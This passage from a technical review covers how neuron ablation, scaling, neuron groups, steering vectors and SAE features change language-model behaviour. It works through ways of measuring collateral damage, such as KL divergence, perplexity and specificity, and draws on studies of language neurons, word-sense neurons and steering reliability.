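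A single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Single neurons may behave differently, but comparing the length of the answers and the amount of explanation in them takes little effort and is worth doing even if the neuron's record shows no sign of a problem there. Comparing directions in advance cannot replace the test, because in Ong and colleagues' experiments the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

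### KL divergence, perplexity and accuracy

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a given text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t))

Here p(x_t) is the probability of the token that actually comes next. Perplexity does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5, and an ablation changes the probabilities of two others from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4. The perplexity at that token is 2 before and after the ablation, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42.

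*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, classifies accuracy and perplexity as capability metrics, and KL divergence and the share of answers that change between right and wrong as distance metrics. A damage test needs both types, because a distance metric detects changes but not whether they are harmful. In Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), for example, two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B produced the same KL divergence on maths problems, 0.10, and changed almost the same share of top tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

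An average KL doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. Ablating a neuron that is inactive on most tokens tends to change a few predictions a lot and leave the rest unchanged. Sorting the random text by KL and reading the tokens with the highest KL may reveal a concept that the record missed.

Felicio recommends total variation for comparing results across texts. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's token probabilities with and without the change. In 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. That ratio depends on changes that scatter the logits much like random noise, but a neuron always pushes the residual stream along one line, so the ratio may not hold here. Counting the changed tokens directly is better when the model can be run with and without the change.

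### Specificity

Specificity is the effect on the target relative to the effect on everything else:

specificity = target effect / off-target effect

Both effects should be measured in the same unit, such as the average size of the shift in a margin. If ablating the imaginary neuron shifts the margin by 1.6 logits on plural subjects, 0.8 on collective nouns and 0.2 on brackets, its specificity is 2 against collective nouns and 8 against brackets. A single average would hide the specificity of 2, which is the figure that matters to someone writing about sports teams.

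The specificity ratio needs to be reported with the size of the target effect. A neuron that shifts the target by 0.01 and everything else by 0.0001 has a specificity of 100 but gives no usable control.

Specificity can also depend on the dose. For small doses, a margin shifts in proportion to the dose, whereas KL grows with its square. Halving the dose then halves the target effect but cuts the KL on random text to a quarter, so the weaker intervention looks twice as specific. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this problem by adjusting the strength of each steering direction until the average KL on neutral sentences reaches a fixed value, and then comparing the target effects. The same procedure works for neurons, although Sadeghi and Becker warn that an equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of particular tasks.

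Their results also give a reason not to choose a neuron only because it detects a concept well. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the direction that best detected the concept was never the one that best steered it when directions were compared at the same level of side effects.

### How a general benchmark dilutes damage

Many researchers check for damage with a general benchmark, which averages over many questions unrelated to the neuron. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and an ablation affects only the 1% that cover one subject, where accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. The model loses 40 correct answers, which lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A reader would consider that drop negligible, although the model now fails most questions on that subject.

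Comparing the answers one by one helps, but the damage can still be hard to distinguish from harmless changes. If the ablation also changes 300 other answers at random, each equally likely to get better or worse, their net effect has a standard deviation of about 17 answers, so a loss of 40 barely stands out. A separate test of the 100 affected questions would show a drop of 40 percentage points.

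When Haider and colleagues zeroed coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B to remove one news topic, accuracy on the other topics dropped by 66 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, fell only from 53% to 51%. The rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text was a much clearer sign of damage, but it could not show that the other news topics were affected.

### Neurons linked to hundreds of features

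The number of concepts in a neuron's record may help to predict damage. Bofan Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small in *Signal in the Noise*. (Bofan Gong is not the Gong of *Conditional Co-Ablation*.) Their "neurons" are coordinates of vectors as wide as the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

Gong and colleagues counted features using sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features. A language model described every feature, and a clustering algorithm merged features whose descriptions had a similarity above 0.4, so features for several dog breeds, for instance, might count as one. They then linked each cluster to the three coordinates most closely aligned with it and dropped links weaker than 0.2. A coordinate's degree of polysemanticity is the number of clusters still linked to it. More than a third of the linked coordinates had only one or two clusters,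 while a few had over 500.

Next they multiplied the coordinates' activations by factors from 0 to 20 and measured how far the prediction moved towards the linked features:

c = Σ_v p(v) · max_{u∈T} cos(e_v, e_u)

Here T is the set of tokens that most strongly activate a feature, and e_v is the vector for token v. Probability that moves to "Paris" counts towards a feature for London because the two words have similar vectors.

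Coordinates linked to more clusters generally shifted the output more. For those linked to over 500, masking (multiplying by 0) had less effect than it did for less polysemantic coordinates, but amplifying changed the output far more.

Part of this asymmetry arises because multiplying an activation by 20 changes it 19 times as much as multiplying it by 0. That doesn't explain why masking the most polysemantic coordinates had so little effect. Other coordinates may carry the same information, so that the model can work without any one of them, although the experiment didn't test this. The size of the activations may also matter, since the same factor changes a large activation more.

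Results from two small models, scored only on the next token, don't support a general law about polysemantic neurons. The asymmetry is still a good reason to test for damage with the operation, sign and dose one intends to use, because multiplying such a unit by 10 could do much more damage than ablating it.

### One word with two meanings

Counting a neuron's features can overstate how many separate concepts it encodes if the neuron responds to a word regardless of its meaning. A neuron that is active for both a savings bank and a river bank may be responding only to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from the word and how much from the meaning. They tested true MLP neurons in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 nouns and verbs with two distinct meanings.

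They compared activations at the chosen word in pairs of sentences, which fell into four groups:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | Two unrelated words |

If neurons mainly encoded meaning, "bank" and "lender" would produce more similar activations than the two kinds of bank. In all nine models, the average similarity was higher for the same word with different meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of this difference as

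R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

where each M is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

R isn't itself the share of the overlap due to the word. Suppose sharing a word adds W to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds V, and the two simply add up. Then R = (W − V)/(W + V), and the word's share is

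W / (W + V) = (1 + R) / 2

By this calculation, the word accounts for about 87% of the extra overlap in GPT-2's first layer and about 65% in its last. In Llama 2 70B, averaged over the layers, R is 0.45 and the word's share is nearly three quarters. These figures are approximate because the two contributions don't add up perfectly.

The neurons probably inherit much of this from the input, because GPT-2's token vectors already have an R of 0.71 before the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLP blocks amplify the effect, but only the first layer exceeds 0.71, and only slightly. It seems more likely that the model starts from the word and gradually computes its meaning.

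The study also applied a standard measure of polysemanticity to these sentences. For the neurons it flagged, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. This figure applies only to words with several meanings, and many neurons could still respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

### Ablating one meaning

To find neurons that distinguish the meanings, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

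selectivity = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

where μ_A and μ_B are a neuron's average activations for the two meanings and σ is the standard deviation within each meaning. They called a neuron sense-selective if this exceeded 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was more active than the median. In the four smaller models for which they give the layer-by-layer figures, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

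They then ablated groups of 142 GPT-2 neurons for 53 words, replacing each activation at the chosen word with its average. The table shows the change in perplexity, so a positive number means the model predicted the sentences worse.

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
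| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Each selective group acted mainly on its own meaning and had little effect on the other. Ait Hou and Hwa define specificity as the absolute difference between the changes for the two meanings. Specificity averaged 1.59 for the selective groups and 0.24 for the sense-blind neurons, a ratio of 6.6.

Removing the random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 from removing the neurons chosen for meaning A, which makes the result for meaning A less convincing. The result for meaning B is much stronger. But relative to random ablation, removing the neurons for meaning B raised perplexity by 2.94 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.74 on the others, so it affected the other meaning more than it appears from the table.

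A further test supports the distinction between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons. Before ablation, GPT-2 favoured words that fitted the intended meaning in 73% of cases. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and ablating sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point. The effects were weaker in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons produced three to five times the KL of ablating the other groups, compared with only 1.2 to 2.1 times in models with 12 to 13 billion.

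The results fit the formula for scaling, in which the shift in the margin is proportional to the neuron's activation. A sense-blind neuron has about the same activation for both meanings of "bank", so ablating it shifts the margin by about the same amount for each. Ablating a neuron that is active only for the financial meaning does not change the margin for river banks. This advantage applies to ablation and scaling but not to adding a constant, which changes the activation by the same amount for both meanings, however selective the neuron is.

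The best neuron for a precise change is therefore one whose activation differs sharply between the inputs on which behaviour should change and the inputs most easily confused with them. What counts as precise depends on the goal. A neuron that responds to "bank" regardless of its meaning might be the better choice for making a model avoid the word altogether.

Selectivity should be checked on new sentences, because a search through thousands of neurons also finds some that appear selective by chance. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons would pass the threshold of 2 by chance with five sentences per meaning, the minimum in the study, and about 0.03% would with ten, which is close to the study's average.

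### A budget for damage

Instead of testing for damage afterwards, one can limit it when choosing the change. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, do this by giving every MLP neuron in the model its own scaling factor, 1 + Δ_j, and solving

maximise Σ_j g_j Δ_j, subject to ½ Σ_j (F_j + λ) Δ_j² ≤ ε

Here g_j estimates how much scaling neuron j promotes the target behaviour. It comes from the gradient of the log-probability of marked words, such as the words that state a correct answer. F_j estimates how quickly scaling the neuron raises the KL on the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. The constant λ prevents extreme changes to neurons with a tiny F_j, and ε is the budget. The solution is

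Δ_j = k · g_j / (F_j + λ)

with k set so that the changes use up the whole budget. Take two neurons and ignore λ. If the first has g = 2 and F = 4 and the second has g = 1 and F = 0.5, the second gets four times as large a change, although it does only half as much for the target per unit of scaling.

By the same formula, the limit ε allows a single neuron to change by at most √(2ε/F), for a gain of |g|·√(2ε/F). Dividing the same limit among 100 equally good neurons gives ten times that gain, as long as the neurons don't interact. CANS accordingly makes small changes to most neurons and large ones to a few. When Wu and colleagues tested it on toxic language and harmful requests, they kept the factors between 0.25 and 1.75. At most 0.352% of neurons reached either bound, which would be about 1,600 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3 8B.

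In one test, CANS promoted truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Average capability is the mean score on three benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Untruthful answers | Average capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.75% | 73.07% |
| CANS | 0.75% | 73.01% |
| 1,000 neurons with the highest gradients, scaled by 1.2 | 14.00% | 72.41% |
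| The same 1,000 neurons, scaled by 1.5 | 3.25% | 68.77% |
| 68 neurons chosen by a classifier, halved | 6.75% | 68.35% |
| The same 68 neurons, set to zero | 0.25% | 55.65% |

As answers become more truthful, capability falls steadily with the other methods but hardly at all with CANS. Raising the budget usually strengthens the effect. In the test on harmful requests, an 80-fold increase reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B complied from 10.00% to 1.75% and lowered capability by 0.68 points. A larger budget doesn't always help, though. On the questions about misconceptions, the best CANS result with Qwen3-4B was a fall from 32.50% to 29.75%.

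The capability scores can't rule out damage concentrated in one area. The three tests have 541, 540 and 570 questions, and the knowledge test has only ten per subject. If accuracy on one subject fell from 80% to 40%, the average across the three tests would drop by only 0.23 points. Much larger unintended changes occurred. For example, halving 105 neurons associated with toxic text raised Qwen3-4B's capability score by about 1.5 points.

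The benchmarks could also miss a more obvious side effect, which is that the model declines to answer more often. The judge model in the misconceptions test scores only whether an answer is truthful, and CANS promoted "I don't know" among other answers, so some of the improvement may come from such replies. Counting them on questions that the model used to answer correctly would settle this.

The budget can miss damage in a similar way because F_j is an average over Wikipedia text. A neuron that matters only for closing brackets in code will have an F_j near zero, so changing it uses almost none of the budget. Wu and colleagues got similar results with a collection of instructions in place of Wikipedia, but measured capability with the same general benchmarks. CANS also treats the damage from changing each neuron as independent of changes to the others, so it can't account for neurons that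 compensate for each other.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take a related approach to steering in general. They look for the new activations that change other features least, and penalize changes more in directions where activations are normally large. A single neuron's write direction is fixed, but one can still choose the dose and the inputs, and set a separate limit for each concept in the neuron's record. For the imaginary neuron, that would mean raising the dose only until the KL on code, collective nouns or random text reaches the limit set for it.

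## Choosing between one neuron, a group of neurons and other units

When one neuron has too little effect on the target behaviour, or too much on others, one can change a group of neurons, a steering vector or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. If the change is a constant, each of these adds a fixed vector to the residual stream:

one neuron: δ·w

group of neurons: Σ_i δ_i·w_i

steering vector: α·v

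SAE feature: β·d

Here w is a neuron's write direction, v is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, and d is the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Adding constants to the activations of a group of neurons in one layer is the same as adding one steering vector. A block has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so a large enough group could produce almost any vector this way. The options are therefore more similar than they seem, and the choice between them depends on how well the added vector fits the behaviour, at which layers it is added, and what determines its size on each input.

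Unlike ablation or scaling, adding a steering vector at a fixed strength changes the model's activations on every input, even where the behaviour is irrelevant. It can therefore affect more inputs, but it is also more likely to cause side effects.

A group can improve both reach and specificity. Suppose that each of five neurons raises the target margin by 0.4 logits and either raises or lowers the margin of an unrelated behaviour by 0.2. Changing all five raises the target margin by 2.0, while the unrelated shifts partly cancel, typically leaving about 0.45 (0.2 × √5). Specificity rises from 2 to about 4.5. But if all five neurons encode the same second concept, their side effects add up to 1.0 and specificity stays at 2. Neurons whose records list different second uses are therefore better choices for a group.

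### Finding a group and its strengths

The neurons with the highest individual scores don't necessarily make the best group, because their effects can interact. Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), the method of Ernst and colleagues, takes this into account. Its units are coordinates of attention-head outputs, but the procedure would work in the same way for MLP neurons. For English–French translation, it goes as follows:

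1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. For each unit, take the difference between its average activations, a′_i.
2. Estimate the effect of adding a′_i as a′_i times the average slope of the correct token's logit. The slopes come from a simplified backward pass much like RelP's.
3. Keep the n units with the largest estimates. The user chooses n.
4. Give each unit a factor s_i, so that the change to it is s_i·a′_i, and adjust the factors to raise the probability of the correct answer. Units can leave or enter the set as long as no more than n have a factor other than zero.

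The last step matters because the estimates treat each unit separately. Suppose the correct logit is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. Raising either one to 2 adds 1 to the logit, so the two estimates sum to 2, but raising both activations adds 3. If the method raises one activation first and then estimates the slope for the other again, the second estimate is 2 and the total is 3, which is correct.

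Ernst and colleagues found interactions between units in Llama 3.2 3B. They drew units from the 16 with the highest estimated effects on translation and changed them one at a time and in pairs. Some units lowered the correct token's logit even though their estimated effects were positive, and the best strength for the change varied a lot from unit to unit.

They tested DSI on 12 tasks. Six require an answer that is not in the prompt: translating a word into French, giving a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, capitalising a word, naming the company behind a product, and judging sentiment. The other six require picking one of three words in the prompt, such as the fruit from "date, penguin, reindeer". The table gives the average accuracy for each group, in that order, on prompts without examples.

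| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.12 |
| Function vector at its best layer | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.43 | not tested |
| 64 units, without step 4 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| 64 units, with step 4 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.96 |
| As many units as the stream has coordinates | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

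A function vector is a steering vector built from the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most across several tasks. Its accuracy in Qwen ranged from 0 to 0.97, depending on the task. With 64 units, DSI's worst result in any of the three models was 0.70.

The comparison gives DSI an advantage, because step 4 trains the set on correct answers, while a function vector is only an average. Without step 4, 64 units still beat the function vector by 9 to 22 percentage points. Ernst and colleagues tuned the overall strength of those units, so tuning may also explain part of this smaller lead.

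In Qwen, 4 to 32 units were enough to activate many of the tasks, and DSI often matched the accuracy of prompts with ten worked examples. Small sets needed to be spread over several layers. When Ernst and colleagues took all the units from one layer a third of the way up the model, sets of 64 or more could still work, but smaller ones did clearly worse. This is a reason not to search for a group only in the same layer as a promising neuron.

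The search takes a lot of computation. With 100 training prompts, up to 50 steps and ten starting points, it can require 50,000 passes through the model for one task, not counting the trial steps in between. It's also unclear how the sets affect other behaviour. The training and test prompts had the same question-and-answer format, and only the first token of the answer counted. Ernst and colleagues did not report what happens if the translation set is active when someone asks for a capital.

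They also applied DSI to longer texts, trying to bring 500 concepts into the answers of each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Steering longer texts took more units, but sets of 1,024 did about as well as sets more than twice or three times that size.

Results from the larger Gemma model give reason to doubt that such sets consist of specialists. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they had steered successfully with 256 units each. The same 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they make up at least a quarter of an average set. The concepts ranged from musical instruments to legal terms, so these units probably do something general, such as helping any concept reach the output. A unit's presence in the set for musical instruments is therefore poor evidence that it represents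 them.

### Groups of language neurons

Much of the evidence on groups of MLP neurons concerns output language. *Language Arithmetics* looks for neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few languages. For each neuron, it takes the share of tokens that activate it in each language, rescales these shares to q_1, q_2 and so on, which add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ_l q_l log q_l

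A neuron equally active in 21 languages has an entropy of 3.04, while one active on 30% of German tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.87. The study filters out neurons that are rarely active in any language, then keeps those with the lowest entropy. The largest selection from Llama 3.1 8B contained 151 neurons for English and 5,687 for Tibetan.

The researchers then asked the model six short questions, such as "How are you today?", in each language and tried to make it answer in another. The prompts did not name the target language. The table shows how often the model answered in the intended language.

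| Change to the target language's neurons | Alone | With the input language's neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Add their average activation in that language | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Add the difference from their average in other languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replace their activation with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Switching off the neurons for the input language helped in every case. This is expected, because the margin between the target and its competitor can grow when the target gains or when the competitor loses. When the researchers switched off only the English neurons on English questions, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian, though some answers stayed in English. Ablating a group of neurons can therefore stop one behaviour without controlling what replaces it.

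A success rate of 55% across 21 languages shows that these neurons have a causal effect, but a model that receives no instruction about the language is fairly easy to steer. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case. They told four instruction-tuned models which language to use and counted how often the output was still in another one. The intervention clamped 2,000 units to their median activation on text in the target language. Half of these units were the best indicators of that language, and the other half were the best indicators of its absence.

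Xie and colleagues tested the four models in six languages on two tasks, question answering and news summaries, for a total of 48 combinations. They report that wrong-language answers fell by only 0.83% on average. A plain average of the 48 results gives a reduction of about 2.5 percentage points, but 70% of the total reduction comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese, where the rate fell by 47 points on questions and 39 on summaries. Without those two results, the average reduction is 0.8 points. Wrong-language answers became more common in 13 of the 48 combinations, by as much as 21 points for BLOOMZ's summaries in Indonesian.

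The average change is small partly because Llama 3 8B gave hardly any wrong-language answers before the intervention, which left little room for improvement. That doesn't explain the result for Llama 2 7B, whose share of Japanese summaries written in the wrong language fell only from 100% to 98%.

Xie and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The intervention usually made words in the target language more probable, but not enough to overtake the model's first choice. It also changed the content of the answers. On Japanese questions, for example, it improved the content of 19% of Llama 3 8B's answers and worsened that of 18%, as measured by similarity to a reference answer. In Llama 2 7B, 20% of answers changed language correctly and 16% changed incorrectly.

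The results are compatible with those of *Language Arithmetics*. Xie and colleagues started from errors that had survived an explicit instruction, where the margin against the target language may well be large. They also replaced activations, which was the weakest operation in *Language Arithmetics*, and did not separately switch off the competing language. Their test is closer to the task of fixing a product that sometimes answers in the wrong language.

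The value that neurons are set to can even make a group look irrelevant. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), setting a group of English neurons to zero did no detectable damage to the prediction of English text, but setting them to their average on other languages had the full effect. On English text, their activations averaged within half a standard deviation of zero, so zero was a normal value for them. For other languages, the distance was 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations, and zeroing worked much better.

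### Neurons against directions on the same questions

*CLaS-Bench* makes a direct comparison possible, because it tests groups of neurons, steering vectors, SAE features and plain instructions on one task. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) has 70 questions in 32 languages, and the model must answer each in a given target language. F is the share of answers in that language, R is their average relevance as scored by a judge model, and the overall score is

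2FR / (F + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of two parts, so it is low if either part is low. An intervention that always produced German but answered only a tenth of the questions sensibly would score 18%. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each method at its best settings.

| Method | Average | German | Danish | Tibetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means in the residual stream | 84.5 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 8.5 |
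| Language neurons | 80.1 | 96.5 | 53.7 | 7.6 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 70.6 | 80.6 | 33.5 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 38.2 |
| Direction from a probe | 48.6 | 83.4 | 35.8 | 5.6 |
| Difference of means among SAE features | 42.3 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 6.1 |

The steering vector works better than the neurons on average, but the neurons do better in eight languages, including German, Hindi and Persian. Most of their shortfall comes from a few other languages, most clearly Danish. The likely reason is that related languages share neurons. *Language Arithmetics* found that Danish and Swedish share 290 neurons, most of each language's set, in the base version of this model. Steering with the Danish neurons would therefore also favour Swedish. A difference of means can subtract what the two languages share, as long as the comparison includes Swedish text.

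This order is the opposite of the one in *Language Arithmetics*, where adding average activations worked better than a difference of means. However, that test seems to have applied the difference only to the selected neurons, since its success rate depends on how many neurons were selected. *CLaS-Bench* applies the difference to the whole residual stream.

Asking the model to answer in English scored only 7.1, far below most other languages, so the prompts need checking before anyone concludes that steering works better than asking. *CLaS-Bench* reports that asking worked better than steering in AxBench, an earlier benchmark of English-language concepts. Asking is also clearly better in *CLaS-Bench* for languages that are rare in the training data. Georgian scores 80.3 with an English instruction, 32.9 with the steering vector and 27.4 with neurons.

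A good average can also hide damage to other languages. *CRANE* (2026) therefore compares the loss on the target language after masking a set of neurons with the largest loss on any other language. It treats language neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. Rahmanisa and colleagues also found that amplifying a language's neurons generally worsened results on tasks in other languages. The same worst-case comparison suits any behaviour that is closely related to others, as past tense is to future tense.

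### Steering vectors that push some answers the wrong way

A steering vector can have a strong average effect and still fail on many inputs. Its effect on the margin, like that of a single neuron's write direction, depends on how later layers process the input, so it can be large on one input, zero on another and negative on a third.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how often this happens. They took 40 sets of two-option questions about opinions, personality and similar traits, built a vector for each set, and applied it at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the margins across the seven strengths. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means the vector pushed the answer the wrong way.

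Some of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, steering worked better when the intended answer was option B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced these answers in the data used to build the vectors, so balancing alone does not remove the problem. Much of the variation in other datasets remained unexplained.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for measurements that predict how unreliable a steering vector will be. He used 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, building each vector from 250 pairs of activations and testing it on 500 new questions. Two measurements predicted larger effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction.

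One measure of a steering vector made by averaging activation differences is the average cosine between the vector and each pair's difference. It shows whether the differences point in similar directions. If the differences all have the same length, this average is roughly the square root of the average cosine between the differences themselves. An average cosine of 0.25 between differences therefore becomes about 0.5 with the vector, so the vector can look more representative than it is.

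The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random positive example lies further along the vector than a random negative one 76% of the time when d′ is 1 and 98% of the time when d′ is 3. In the sets that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped heavily.

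Both measurements need only stored activations, so researchers can use them to rule out a poor vector before steering with it. Most of Braun's vectors were stable after about 150 pairs. He also tried seven ways of writing the prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer.

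### When the right direction depends on the question

Braun's explanation is that one straight line cannot represent some behaviours well. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful vector often exists but that the right layer and strength are hard to find. They studied 20 concepts, such as an apathetic tone or a habit of describing everything in cooking terms, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The best layer varied from concept to concept. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly the same best layer for many of their sets, and both they and Braun used layer 13 for all tests on Llama 2. The results may differ because Robertson and colleagues judged whole answers rather than choices between two options.

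A search over layers and strengths took 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of the best score it eventually found. Robertson and colleagues cut this to 8.2 by searching only the 15 layers where the activation differences agreed most. The restriction clearly lowered the score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

Some concepts remained difficult even with a good search. To find out why, Robertson and colleagues combined five pairs of instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences for each concept. They then compared two averages:

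granularity = (average cosine within a question) / (average cosine over all pairs)

If granularity is close to 1, the direction is the same across questions. If it is 4, for example because the cosine is 0.6 within a question and 0.15 overall, different instructions give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to another.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a concept has a different direction for each of four types of question, and that the four directions are at right angles. A single vector that averages them has a cosine of 0.5 with each. To push by 1 along any one of these directions, the vector must have a length of 2, and most of that push goes in directions that are irrelevant to that type of question.

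Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and to take more trials (0.44). These correlations are moderate, and the first accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. High granularity is therefore a useful sign that a concept may score poorly, but it can't be used to predict the result for one concept. Better search and cleaner prompts helped little with the concepts that had the highest granularity, which supports part of Braun's explanation.

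One remedy is to compute the steering vector from the input. HyperSteer, as Ernst and colleagues describe it, uses a second network that takes the model's internal state as input and produces a vector to match. According to Robertson and colleagues, such methods can give strong control, but they are harder to train, have more settings and are less interpretable. Anyone trying to explain why the model changed its answer would also have to explain the second network.

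The other remedy is to leave out the parts of a vector that do harm. If one coordinate raises the target margin by 3 and another lowers it by 2, using only the first raises the margin by 3 instead of 1. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* found that changing single coordinates of a block's output could work better than steering the whole block. The gain depends on the behaviour, though. In Zhang, Duan and colleagues' experiment on ambiguous questions, the whole vector made Gemma abstain about five times as often as the vector's best coordinate did. Keeping only a few coordinates helps when they carry the useful signal, but loses most of that signal when it is spread over thousands.

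### Features from autoencoders and from specially trained models

SAE features are a possible replacement for neurons with several meanings, because each feature is meant to have only one. In *CLaS-Bench*, however, they were much worse than neurons at steering output language, scoring 42.3 against 80.1. This is weak evidence against steering with a single well-chosen feature, because the benchmark steered along a difference that could involve many features. Autoencoders were also available for only five of the model's layers, and their training data may have included little text in some languages. *CLaS-Bench* cites an earlier study that changed one feature and produced the intended language up to 90% of the time.

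Features can also cover more than one concept. Ernst and colleagues took concepts from AxBench that come from automatic descriptions of SAE features. One description is "references to big data technologies and hadron physics", probably because "hadron" and Hadoop, a tool for processing large datasets, both start with "had". Turning this feature down to remove mentions of data tools could also disturb texts about particle physics, so a feature needs the same kind of record as a neuron.

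If an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, whatever it fails to reconstruct is lost, and the output changes even when no feature has been altered. *CLaS-Bench* avoided this by adding the missing part back. Anyone who steers with a feature should do the same, or add the feature's vector to the original activations. Training an autoencoder for a new model or layer also takes far more work than averaging activations over 150 pairs of prompts, so it is hard to justify for one behaviour unless neurons and vectors have already failed. For circuits such as subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that the sets of MLP neurons were about as small as the sets of autoencoder features.

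A more drastic option is to train the language model itself so that its units are easier to interpret. A TopK language model keeps only the k largest entries of a layer's activation vector at each token and sets the others to zero. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections and what it does is easier to trace. Both restrictions limit how the model can compute, and sparser weights reduce what a model of a given size can do. Neither method can be applied to a model already in use without new training, so they are better suited to research on how a behaviour works than to repairing an existing product.

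### Matching the unit to the measurements

Researchers have reported single neurons that gate a broad behaviour such as refusal. Usually, though, many neurons share an effect, as in verb agreement, where around 200 neurons account for the margin between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Even a neuron with a strong effect may have substitutes, as in the communities of neurons that promote the same kind of word. If steering one neuron fails, it's worth checking the strength, sign and replacement value of the intervention before moving to a larger unit.

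A fair choice also requires comparing the options at the same level of side effects, such as an equal KL divergence on neutral text. The table assumes such a comparison, but the comparisons above mostly use each method's best settings for the target behaviour, and the scores for DSI's 12 tasks include no measure of damage. The comparison should also include a plain instruction, which needs no setup and did better than any internal change on several rare languages.

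| Measurement | Option it favours | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron shifts the margin on nearly all target inputs and hardly at all on the inputs most easily confused with them | One neuron, ablated or scaled | Its other uses, including rare ones |
| The neuron is inactive on target inputs, but a moderate dose produces the behaviour and keeps the text coherent | One neuron, with an added constant | Every kind of text, since the constant affects all of it |
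| Ablating each of several neurons does little, but ablating them together does a lot | A group | Whether its neurons share a side effect |
| Several neurons help, but their best strengths differ or depend on one another | A group with fitted strengths, as in DSI | New prompt formats and unrelated tasks |
| Activation differences agree across questions, and d′ is high at some layer | A steering vector | The share of inputs that move the wrong way |
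| Activation differences agree within each question but not between questions | A vector that depends on the input, or one for each type of question | Whether the gain justifies the extra training |
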